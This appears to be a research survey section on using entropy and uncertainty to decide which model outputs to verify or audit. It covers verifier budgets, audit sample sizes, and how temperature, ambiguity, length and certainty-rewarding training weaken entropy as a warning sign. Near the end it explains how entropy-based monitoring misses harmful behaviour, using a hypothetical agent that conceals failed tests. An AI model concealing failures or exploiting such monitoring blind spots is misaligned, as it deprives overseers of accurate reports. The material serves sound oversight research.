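*Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (da Luz, Brandão and colleagues, 2026) presents Partial Reasoning Guided by Uncertainty (PREGU), a method that interrupts a solution at the first token whose entropy reaches 3.0 bits (2.08 nats), the entropy of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. PREGU collects five such partial solutions, then tries small variations in the internal representation from which each one continues. It keeps the result that scores best for coherence and for correctness, which the model itself judges.

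Da Luz and colleagues compared PREGU with Soft Reasoning, an earlier method that runs the same search only from the start of the answer. With LLaMA-3-8B, PREGU raised accuracy from 28.2% to 35.2% on GSM-Hard, a difficult set of word problems, and from 79.4% to 82.6% on GSM8K. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, accuracy fell slightly, from 88.2% to 87.4%. The words that triggered high entropy included "For", "Given" and "Since", so PREGU often stops where the reasoning could go several ways. Those may be good places to search for alternatives even when nothing has gone wrong. But da Luz and colleagues did not compare PREGU with stopping at random points, and they leave measuring how much computation it uses to future work. The threshold is also fixed at 3 bits, so if further training pushed entropy below that everywhere, PREGU would never interrupt the model.

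Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, allocates calls to a verifier, a separate model that judges whether a proposed step is acceptable. At each point in a mathematics solution, the system discards proposals that break explicit rules, such as those with undefined symbols, and ranks the rest with a learned score. The number it sends to the verifier is

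$$k(w) = k_{\text{base}}\left(1 + \beta\left(\frac{\sigma(w)}{\bar\sigma} - 1\right)\right),$$

within fixed limits. Here $\sigma(w)$ is the spread of the scores at point $w$ and $\bar\sigma$ is a typical spread. This is a measure of uncertainty, but it is not entropy. With $k_{\text{base}} = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, a point with twice the typical spread gets eight calls.

| Method, with Llama 3.2 1B | Verifier calls per problem | Accuracy |
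|---|---|---|
| Verify every proposal | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Discard invalid proposals first | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Also rank them, with a fixed number of calls | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Also vary the number of calls | 44.8 | 55.2% |

Beam search, which keeps the four best partial solutions at each stage, reached 51.8% with 64 calls. The full method therefore used 30% fewer calls, although the paper's abstract reports 44%. Qu argues that more calls are worthwhile at points where many proposals have similar scores, but the formula gives those points fewer calls when $\beta$ is positive. The gain from varying the number of calls is encouraging, but Qu's explanation for it may be wrong.

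Other systems use confidence to decide which complete solutions to trust. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample up to 512 solutions to a problem and choose the answer by vote. They define confidence in a token as the average of $-\log p$ over the $k$ most likely candidates, which is high when the runners-up are very improbable. With two candidates, it is 0.69 at even odds and 2.31 at 99 to 1. They average it over stretches of about 2,000 tokens because averaging over a whole solution can mask a weak passage.

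Keeping only the 10% of solutions with the most confident endings raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition from 82.3% to 87.4%. The same filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on another competition, HMMT 2025, from 92.9% to 88.9%, which Fu and colleagues attribute to confidence in wrong solutions. Keeping 90% left that score unchanged. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gain and the loss each amount to between one and two problems. The method can also abandon a solution as soon as its confidence drops too far. Doing so on AIME 2025 cut GPT-OSS-120B's token use by 84.7% while accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%, though part of the reduction came from stopping once the answers agreed.

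### The place and stakes of a step

A step's role in the task may matter more than the model's uncertainty about it. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fix bugs in real software. In a preliminary experiment, the agent MiniMax-M2.7 proposed five actions at selected steps, and a verifier chose which to carry out. Another model sorted the steps into phases: exploring the code, fixing it, validating the fix and closing out the task. The table covers the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and gives costs relative to the agent alone.

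| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Closeout | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| Fixing | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Validation | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Exploration | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |

Checking only the few closeout steps did at least as well as checking every step, at much lower cost, while checking at a fixed interval did not help. This ranking is uncertain because each kind of checking was run only once, and closeout checking beat checking every fifth step by only eight tasks. The three runs without checks had a reported spread of ±1.4 percentage points, nearly as large as that gap. The cost figures for selective checking also exclude the model that labeled the phases.

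The final system replaces the phases with a trained four-billion-parameter model that scores each proposed action. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the same model picks the best. Over repeated runs, this raised the share of resolved tasks from 75.5% to 77.2% while checking 3.4% of steps, at 1.09 times the cost. With a different agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3%.

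Zou and colleagues define the gain from a check as the expected success rate of the best proposal minus that of an ordinary one. Entropy can be a misleading guide to this gain. Suppose an agent is equally likely to list files with either of two commands, and both lead to success 75% of the time. Entropy is 0.69 nats, but a check gains nothing. At another step, the agent is 95% likely to submit its work, with a 60% chance of success, and 5% likely to run the tests first, with an 80% chance. Entropy is only 0.20 nats, yet choosing the best of five proposals raises the chance of success by 3.5 percentage points.

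The gain depends on the agent sometimes proposing the better action. If training has cut the chance of running the tests from 5% to 0.1%, the same check gains less than a tenth of a point. Entropy collapse therefore weakens both the checks that compare a model's own proposals and the signal that would trigger them. A check that tests the action directly, for example by running the code, doesn't have this weakness.

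In experiments by Dip and colleagues, whether an attempt had finished was also a strong guide to which answers to check. When Qwen3-4B checked all 1,319 of its GSM8K answers, accuracy stayed at 93.4%. Checking raised the number of correct answers from 6 to 20 among the 38 attempts that the length limit had cut off, but lowered it by about 14 among the finished attempts. Checking only the 3% of answers chosen by a small trained model raised accuracy to 94.5%. A classifier using simple features, such as the attempt's length and whether it had finished, did equally well. Allowing longer attempts from the start also reached 94.5%, with fewer tokens.

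None of these experiments compares entropy with place or completeness on the same steps, so they can't show which best predicts the value of a check. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, a high-entropy step was at most 2.8 times as likely as an average one to contain the first error, but deleting a customer's records can cause thousands of times the loss of misreading a file name. Where losses differ that much, a system should rank steps by stakes first and use entropy to choose among steps with similar stakes.

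Higher stakes do not always make an imperfect check more useful. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an agent that can act, abstain or first verify the information it would act on. Suppose that information is wrong 10% of the time, the verifier is right 90% of the time, and abstaining costs $5. The chance of error is then 1.2% after a pass and 50% after a failure. The agent should act even after a failure if a mistake would cost less than $10, and abstain even after a pass if it would cost more than $410. The check is useful only between those amounts, because outside them its result can't change the decision.

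Some checks use few enough resources to run on every action, so there is no need to choose which actions to check. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes checking each action against fixed rules before it takes effect and blocking it if it would miss its intended target. The rules occasionally block a valid action, which the agent can retry.

### Random audits of low-entropy outputs

A system that checks only high-entropy steps collects no evidence about the others. Some errors come with low entropy, as the experiments on abstention showed, and *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) also notes overconfident hallucinations among low-entropy tokens. The success rate on checked cases might be high while errors accumulated in the unchecked ones. Developers who refit their risk curve using only checked cases would have no data for the low-entropy end.

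The remedy is to set aside part of the budget for random audits of unflagged outputs. If a share $e$ of these are wrong, the chance that $n$ audits include at least one error is

$$1 - (1-e)^n.$$

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, an auditor must check at least $n = \log 0.05 / \log(1-e)$ randomly sampled outputs, where $e$ is the error rate. This is roughly $3/e$ when errors are rare. If the auditor recognizes only a share $s$ of the errors, $se$ replaces $e$.

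| Error rate among unflagged outputs | Audits needed with a perfect auditor | Audits needed if the auditor misses a third of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 89 |
| 1% | 299 | 448 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,493 |

The last column is realistic for automated auditors. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that the strongest model it tested judged 81.6% of agents' steps correctly but located the first error in only 65.8% of cases. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring tendency for such verifiers to accept flawed solutions, especially their own or those of a related or stronger model. An audit therefore needs evidence the original model did not supply, such as a test result, a source document or an expert's judgment.

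Finding one error shows that the blind spot exists, but estimating the error rate takes many more audits. If the true rate is about 5%, measuring it to within two percentage points takes around 460 audits. If 299 audits find no errors, and the audits never miss one, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

Audits can also detect a change after further training. In the earlier deferral example, entropy collapse raised the error rate among unreviewed cases from 2.5% to 6.25%. Suppose the manager audits 100 unreviewed cases drawn at random from a large stream and raises an alarm at five or more errors. The audit would detect the collapse 76% of the time, and if there were no collapse, it would raise a false alarm 11% of the time. Larger samples would improve both figures.

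Sampling separately at each level of confidence shows where the errors are. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) does this to compare models. It divides the more confident half of their solutions into five bands and has another model grade 50 random solutions from each. If 5% of the solutions in a band were flawed, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 92% of the time. If 1% were flawed, it would include one only about 40% of the time. A deployed system could use the same design and sample more heavily where mistakes would do more harm. To estimate the overall error rate, it would then need to weight each group's results by that group's share of all outputs.

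## What changes entropy without changing the risk of error

Developers can use audits to estimate the error rate at each level of entropy, but the estimate holds only while entropy varies for the same reasons it did during the audits. Entropy rises when a question has several good answers. It falls when someone lowers the sampling temperature, or when training rewards certainty regardless of whether the answer is correct. Each of these can happen without changing how often the model is wrong.

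### Several valid answers

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of Certainty* why entropy tracks missing knowledge. They define epistemic uncertainty as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p)$, where $p$ is the model's distribution over the meanings of its answers and $p^*$ is the true distribution. If only one answer $y^*$ is right, this equals $-\log p(y^*)$, and high entropy guarantees that it is large, because a spread-out distribution can't put much probability on any answer. For example, if the entropy over two answers is 0.5 nats, neither can have a probability above 80%, so epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.22 nats.

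Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee of accuracy, and the strength of that guarantee depends on the model's average loss. A model that gives a wrong answer a probability of at least 99% has a loss of at least 4.6 nats on that question. If its average loss over all questions is 0.3 nats, and it is at least 99% sure on 70% of them, then at most 9% of those confident answers can be wrong. With an average loss of 1 nat, the limit is 31%. Training that makes a model surer of its mistakes raises the average loss, which weakens the guarantee.

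Both guarantees fail when a question has several correct answers. One test question asks for a component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. A model that knows this and picks evenly among them has an entropy of 1.10 nats and is never wrong. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed from $p$ alone can solve this problem, because with $K$ possible answers, every $p$ matches one possible true distribution exactly and differs from another by at least $\log K$.

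To test this, they estimated the true answer distributions from how often English Wikipedia mentions each valid answer together with the question's key terms. The questions came from AmbigQA and from a dataset that *MAQA* (2024) introduced. The table shows how well semantic entropy ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, with scores that appear to be AUROC. Each cell gives the base model's score, then the instruction-tuned model's.

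| Model | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA, extended | AmbigQA, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.61 → 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 → 0.76 | 0.55 → 0.53 | 0.66 → 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.87 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.57 |

Disagreement among the three models did no better, dropping from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to about 0.50 on the extended MAQA. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores even ranked the risk of error in reverse. The table also shows that, on TriviaQA, instruction tuning made entropy clearly worse at ranking the risk of error for Gemma and Qwen but slightly better for Llama.

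However, epistemic uncertainty in this sense differs from the risk of error. A model that always names oxygen has a distribution far from Wikipedia's, but its answer is always correct. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) scored correctness instead. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it.

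Three instruction-tuned models answered 65% to 69% of single-answer questions correctly and 71% to 77% of questions with several valid answers. The models therefore made fewer errors on questions with several valid answers, although extra valid answers tend to spread probability out. The uncertainty scores that Goloburda and colleagues tested tracked correctness most closely on single-answer questions.

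The incomplete questions caused the opposite problem. The models nearly always picked one reading and answered it without asking what the user meant, so entropy can be low even though the question doesn't show which reading is right. This may be why *MAQA* reports a smaller drop in AUROC on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions than on its own questions with several answers. For the incomplete questions, Qwen2.5-14B's own confidence rating, requested in a second step, worked better than any score based on probabilities or agreement.

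### Separating ambiguity from missing knowledge

One way to measure ambiguity is to have a model write several clarifications $c$ of the question and answer each of them. The estimate is the entropy that the clarifications remove:

$$A(x) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[H(Y \mid x, c)\right].$$

The question of when *The Office* ended is ambiguous because the show has a British and an American version. If the two are equally plausible and the model knows both dates, $A$ is 0.69 nats. If the model knows only the American date and gives it for both versions, $A$ is zero even though the question is still ambiguous. Nahum and colleagues call this suppression. Conversely, $A$ is above zero for a clear question when a model answers two wordings of it differently.

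The paper's alternative method skips the answers and instead groups the clarifications by meaning and takes the entropy over those groups. This used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens and raised the average AUROC for detecting ambiguous inputs from 0.609 to 0.633, which is still weak.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether a predicted ambiguity score helps predict errors. They measured the benefit of rejecting uncertain answers on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-14B, adding the ambiguity score to semantic entropy raised the result from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. For a question about the number of levels in Pac-Man, which has two defensible answers, the estimated chance of error was 74% with semantic entropy alone and nearly zero with the ambiguity score added.

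Ambiguity may not explain all of this gain. When the researchers used the true ambiguity labels instead of predicted ones, the results were only 0.471 and 0.673, so the predicted score probably carries other information about errors. A predictor that already combined six uncertainty scores also gained much less, going from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA. On both datasets, the researchers chose their settings and reported their results on the same questions, which tends to overstate a method's performance.

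### Temperature and prompt wording

Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with 0.3, and the user always receives the likelier one. At temperature 1, ten samples all agree 3% of the time. At temperature 0.3, the likelier answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all ten agree 56% of the time. The semantic entropy measured from the ten samples is then zero in more than half of trials, but the user's answer and its chance of being wrong do not change.

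In Liu's study of TruthfulQA, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 reduced the share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group from 62% to 38%. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, reports the best results at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0. Taking more samples also improved the results, with little gain beyond about 15.

When the temperature changes, the ranking of responses by entropy changes less than the entropy values themselves. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 for one small model on 500 mathematics problems. The AUROC of average token entropy rose with temperature. Entropy totals over the whole response had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.84 and remained among the best predictors of errors at every temperature tested. A team that changes the temperature may therefore be able to keep the same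 entropy score, but it has to choose a new threshold.

Prompt wording affects stated confidence in particular. According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all made models report higher confidence and weakened the link between that confidence and the models' token probabilities. Larger models may be steadier under mild rewording. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two phrasings of a request for confidence on 100 queries to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. But the correlation would be the same even if one phrasing raised every score equally, which would let more answers past a fixed threshold.

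Changing a prompt usually changes the answer too, which makes the prompt's effect on confidence hard to interpret. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) avoids this by keeping the question and answer fixed and measuring the answer's token probabilities in different prompt contexts.

### Answer length

The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token. At 95% per token, a five-token answer has a probability of 77% and a 40-token answer 13%, even if the longer one only adds a polite preamble. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that this length effect can also distort experiments that compare uncertainty scores. Many of those experiments use overlap in wording with a reference answer to measure correctness. Some overlap measures penalize long answers, so a score that rates long answers as uncertain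 appears to detect errors when it is only detecting length.

In one set of tests, answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty scores at predicting errors when word overlap or text embeddings were used to grade answers. When another language model graded them, length ranked last. The model's grades also agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers. AUROC figures from older papers that relied on word overlap should therefore be read with some caution.

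Response length can itself help predict errors. In Liu's mathematics test, described earlier, it predicted them better than entropy did. *UMAS* (2026), which scores the output of several models working together, estimates how much of the score's performance comes from length. The score's AUROC was 0.745 over all responses and 0.693 in comparisons between responses of similar length. Its lead over the best competing score narrowed from 12 points to 8. Averaging log-probabilities instead of summing them made the score perform worse, so a simple correction for length can also remove useful information.

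### The grouping method

Mistakes in grouping answers by meaning can raise or lower semantic entropy. If ten answers all name Paris but the grouping program puts five short ones in one group and five long ones in another, the entropy is 0.69 nats instead of zero. If the program merges five answers naming Paris with five naming Madrid, the entropy is zero instead of 0.69 nats.

The usual tools for comparing answers often rate equivalent answers as different and contradictory answers as similar. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested these tools on 1,000 pairs of answers for each mistake. Classifiers that test whether one answer implies another gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length. A general sentence encoder gave an average of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on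 the key fact.

Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder specifically for this task. They sampled several answers to each question, treating any two correct answers as equivalent and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. Using this encoder in existing methods improved 120 of 126 results without any change to the language models that produced the answers. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method.

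The cutoff for grouping answers matters as much as the tool used to group them. In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), raising the cutoff from 0.35 to 0.70 merged contradictory answers and lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.65.

The choice of uncertainty measure affects which cases a reviewer sees. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the 10% of questions that each of three measures rated most uncertain for Qwen2.5-32B. Their reported overlap index converts to about 15% shared questions between semantic entropy and a measure based on asking the model whether its answer is true, and about 37% for the closest pair of measures. Random selections would share 10%. Two teams monitoring the same model with different measures would therefore send mostly different cases to review.

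### Reasoning, final answers and access to probabilities

A reasoning model can reach different conclusions on different attempts at a problem and still give each one a probability near 1 when writing it down. Suppose half of its attempts end in 12 and half in 15, and each attempt writes its number with a probability of 99%. The entropy at the answer is 0.06 nats within each attempt, but the entropy of the answers across attempts is 0.69 nats.

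Harmless choices at forking tokens, where the reasoning could continue in several ways, raise the entropy of the reasoning without raising the risk of error. Liu cites an analysis in which RLVR raised the entropy of individual tokens while lowering the entropy of the answers.

Results conflict on where in a response to measure confidence. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) finds that confidence follows accuracy most closely in the last few tokens. Damani and colleagues, as described earlier, found that probabilities in the final answer were nearly useless on mathematics for a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. The two studies used different models and training, so neither position is a safe default.

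An outside user may be unable to calculate token entropy exactly, because it requires the probabilities of all candidate tokens and some interfaces return only the likeliest few. Suppose an interface lists five tokens with probabilities of 0.80, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. These contribute 0.63 nats to the entropy. The remaining 5% could be split evenly among five more tokens or across the whole rest of a 150,000-token vocabulary, so the true entropy is anywhere from 0.86 to 1.38 nats. Without any probabilities, the user has to sample repeatedly and count meanings, or ask the model how sure it is. The result of sampling depends on the temperature and the grouping method, and the model's answer depends on the wording of the request.

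### Training a model to be certain

Some developers use low entropy as the reward itself. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* describes one such method, RENT, which rewards the model for being confident in its own response and needs no reference answers or checking program. Accuracy rose across model families and sizes on five benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics and graduate-level science. The largest gains came from models specialized in mathematics that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, so those gains partly reflect better instruction-following. According to *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), Agarwal and colleagues were the first to study this kind of post-training for language models.

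The entropy formula shows how accuracy can improve without any outside information. A small step that directly lowers entropy changes each logit by

$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi_a\left(\log \pi_a + H\right),$$

so it raises exactly those options whose probability exceeds $e^{-H}$. With two possible answers, the likelier one always gains. Training of this kind therefore helps where the model's first choice is right and entrenches the mistake where it is wrong.

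In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. It gives the right answer with a probability of 80% on 70 of the questions and 40% on the other 30. Training then reduces the entropy of its answers to zero.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sampled answer | 68% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the likeliest answer | 70% | 70% |
| Entropy where the likeliest answer is right | 0.50 nats | 0 |
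| Entropy where the likeliest answer is wrong | 0.67 nats | 0 |
| AUROC for errors in the likeliest answer | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Entropy identified every error before training but identifies none afterward, even though a benchmark would show a small improvement. Real networks share parameters between questions, so training can also change the most likely answer, for better or worse. The example shows only that rising accuracy isn't evidence that entropy still works as a warning.

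Low entropy was informative before training rewarded certainty, because nothing had rewarded the model for being certain when it was wrong. When certainty is rewarded, a model can earn the reward by becoming more certain of any answer, right or wrong, so entropy measures success at the training task. An entropy bonus weakens the signal in the opposite way, by rewarding the model for appearing uncertain when it may not be. The calibration rewards described earlier avoid this problem because they also depend on whether the answer is correct.

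*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows that attackers can also manipulate the confidence a model states. That result concerns stated confidence rather than entropy, but it is a reason not to use a confidence score alone to decide whether a case gets reviewed.

### Harmful behavior at low entropy

Entropy depends on the probabilities, not on which outputs they belong to. Taricco lists this property, called symmetry, among the axioms that Shannon entropy satisfies. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time therefore has the same entropy over that choice as a model that complies 99% of the time.

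The supervised runs on cultural values by Dierking and colleagues, described earlier, are a mild real example. The entropy of a model's choice must have been low whichever side it was trained toward, so if one side had been harmful, we could not have detected that from the entropy.

High entropy during a task also does not show that an agent is unsure of its aim. An agent that always conceals a failed test, in one of eight equally likely ways, has an entropy of 2.08 nats. So does an agent that always reports the failure, in one of eight equally likely wordings. In both cases, all of the entropy comes from how the agent pursues its aim. As with the reward hack described earlier, the choice between concealing and reporting adds entropy only while the agent still does both.

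Averaging entropy across prompts makes rare behavior even harder to detect. If a model behaves differently on one prompt in 1,000, and its entropy on those prompts changes by 2 nats, policy entropy changes by 0.002 nats. Developers who measure each prompt separately have usually tested whether entropy predicts wrong answers. That test can miss harm that an agent does without making a mistake.
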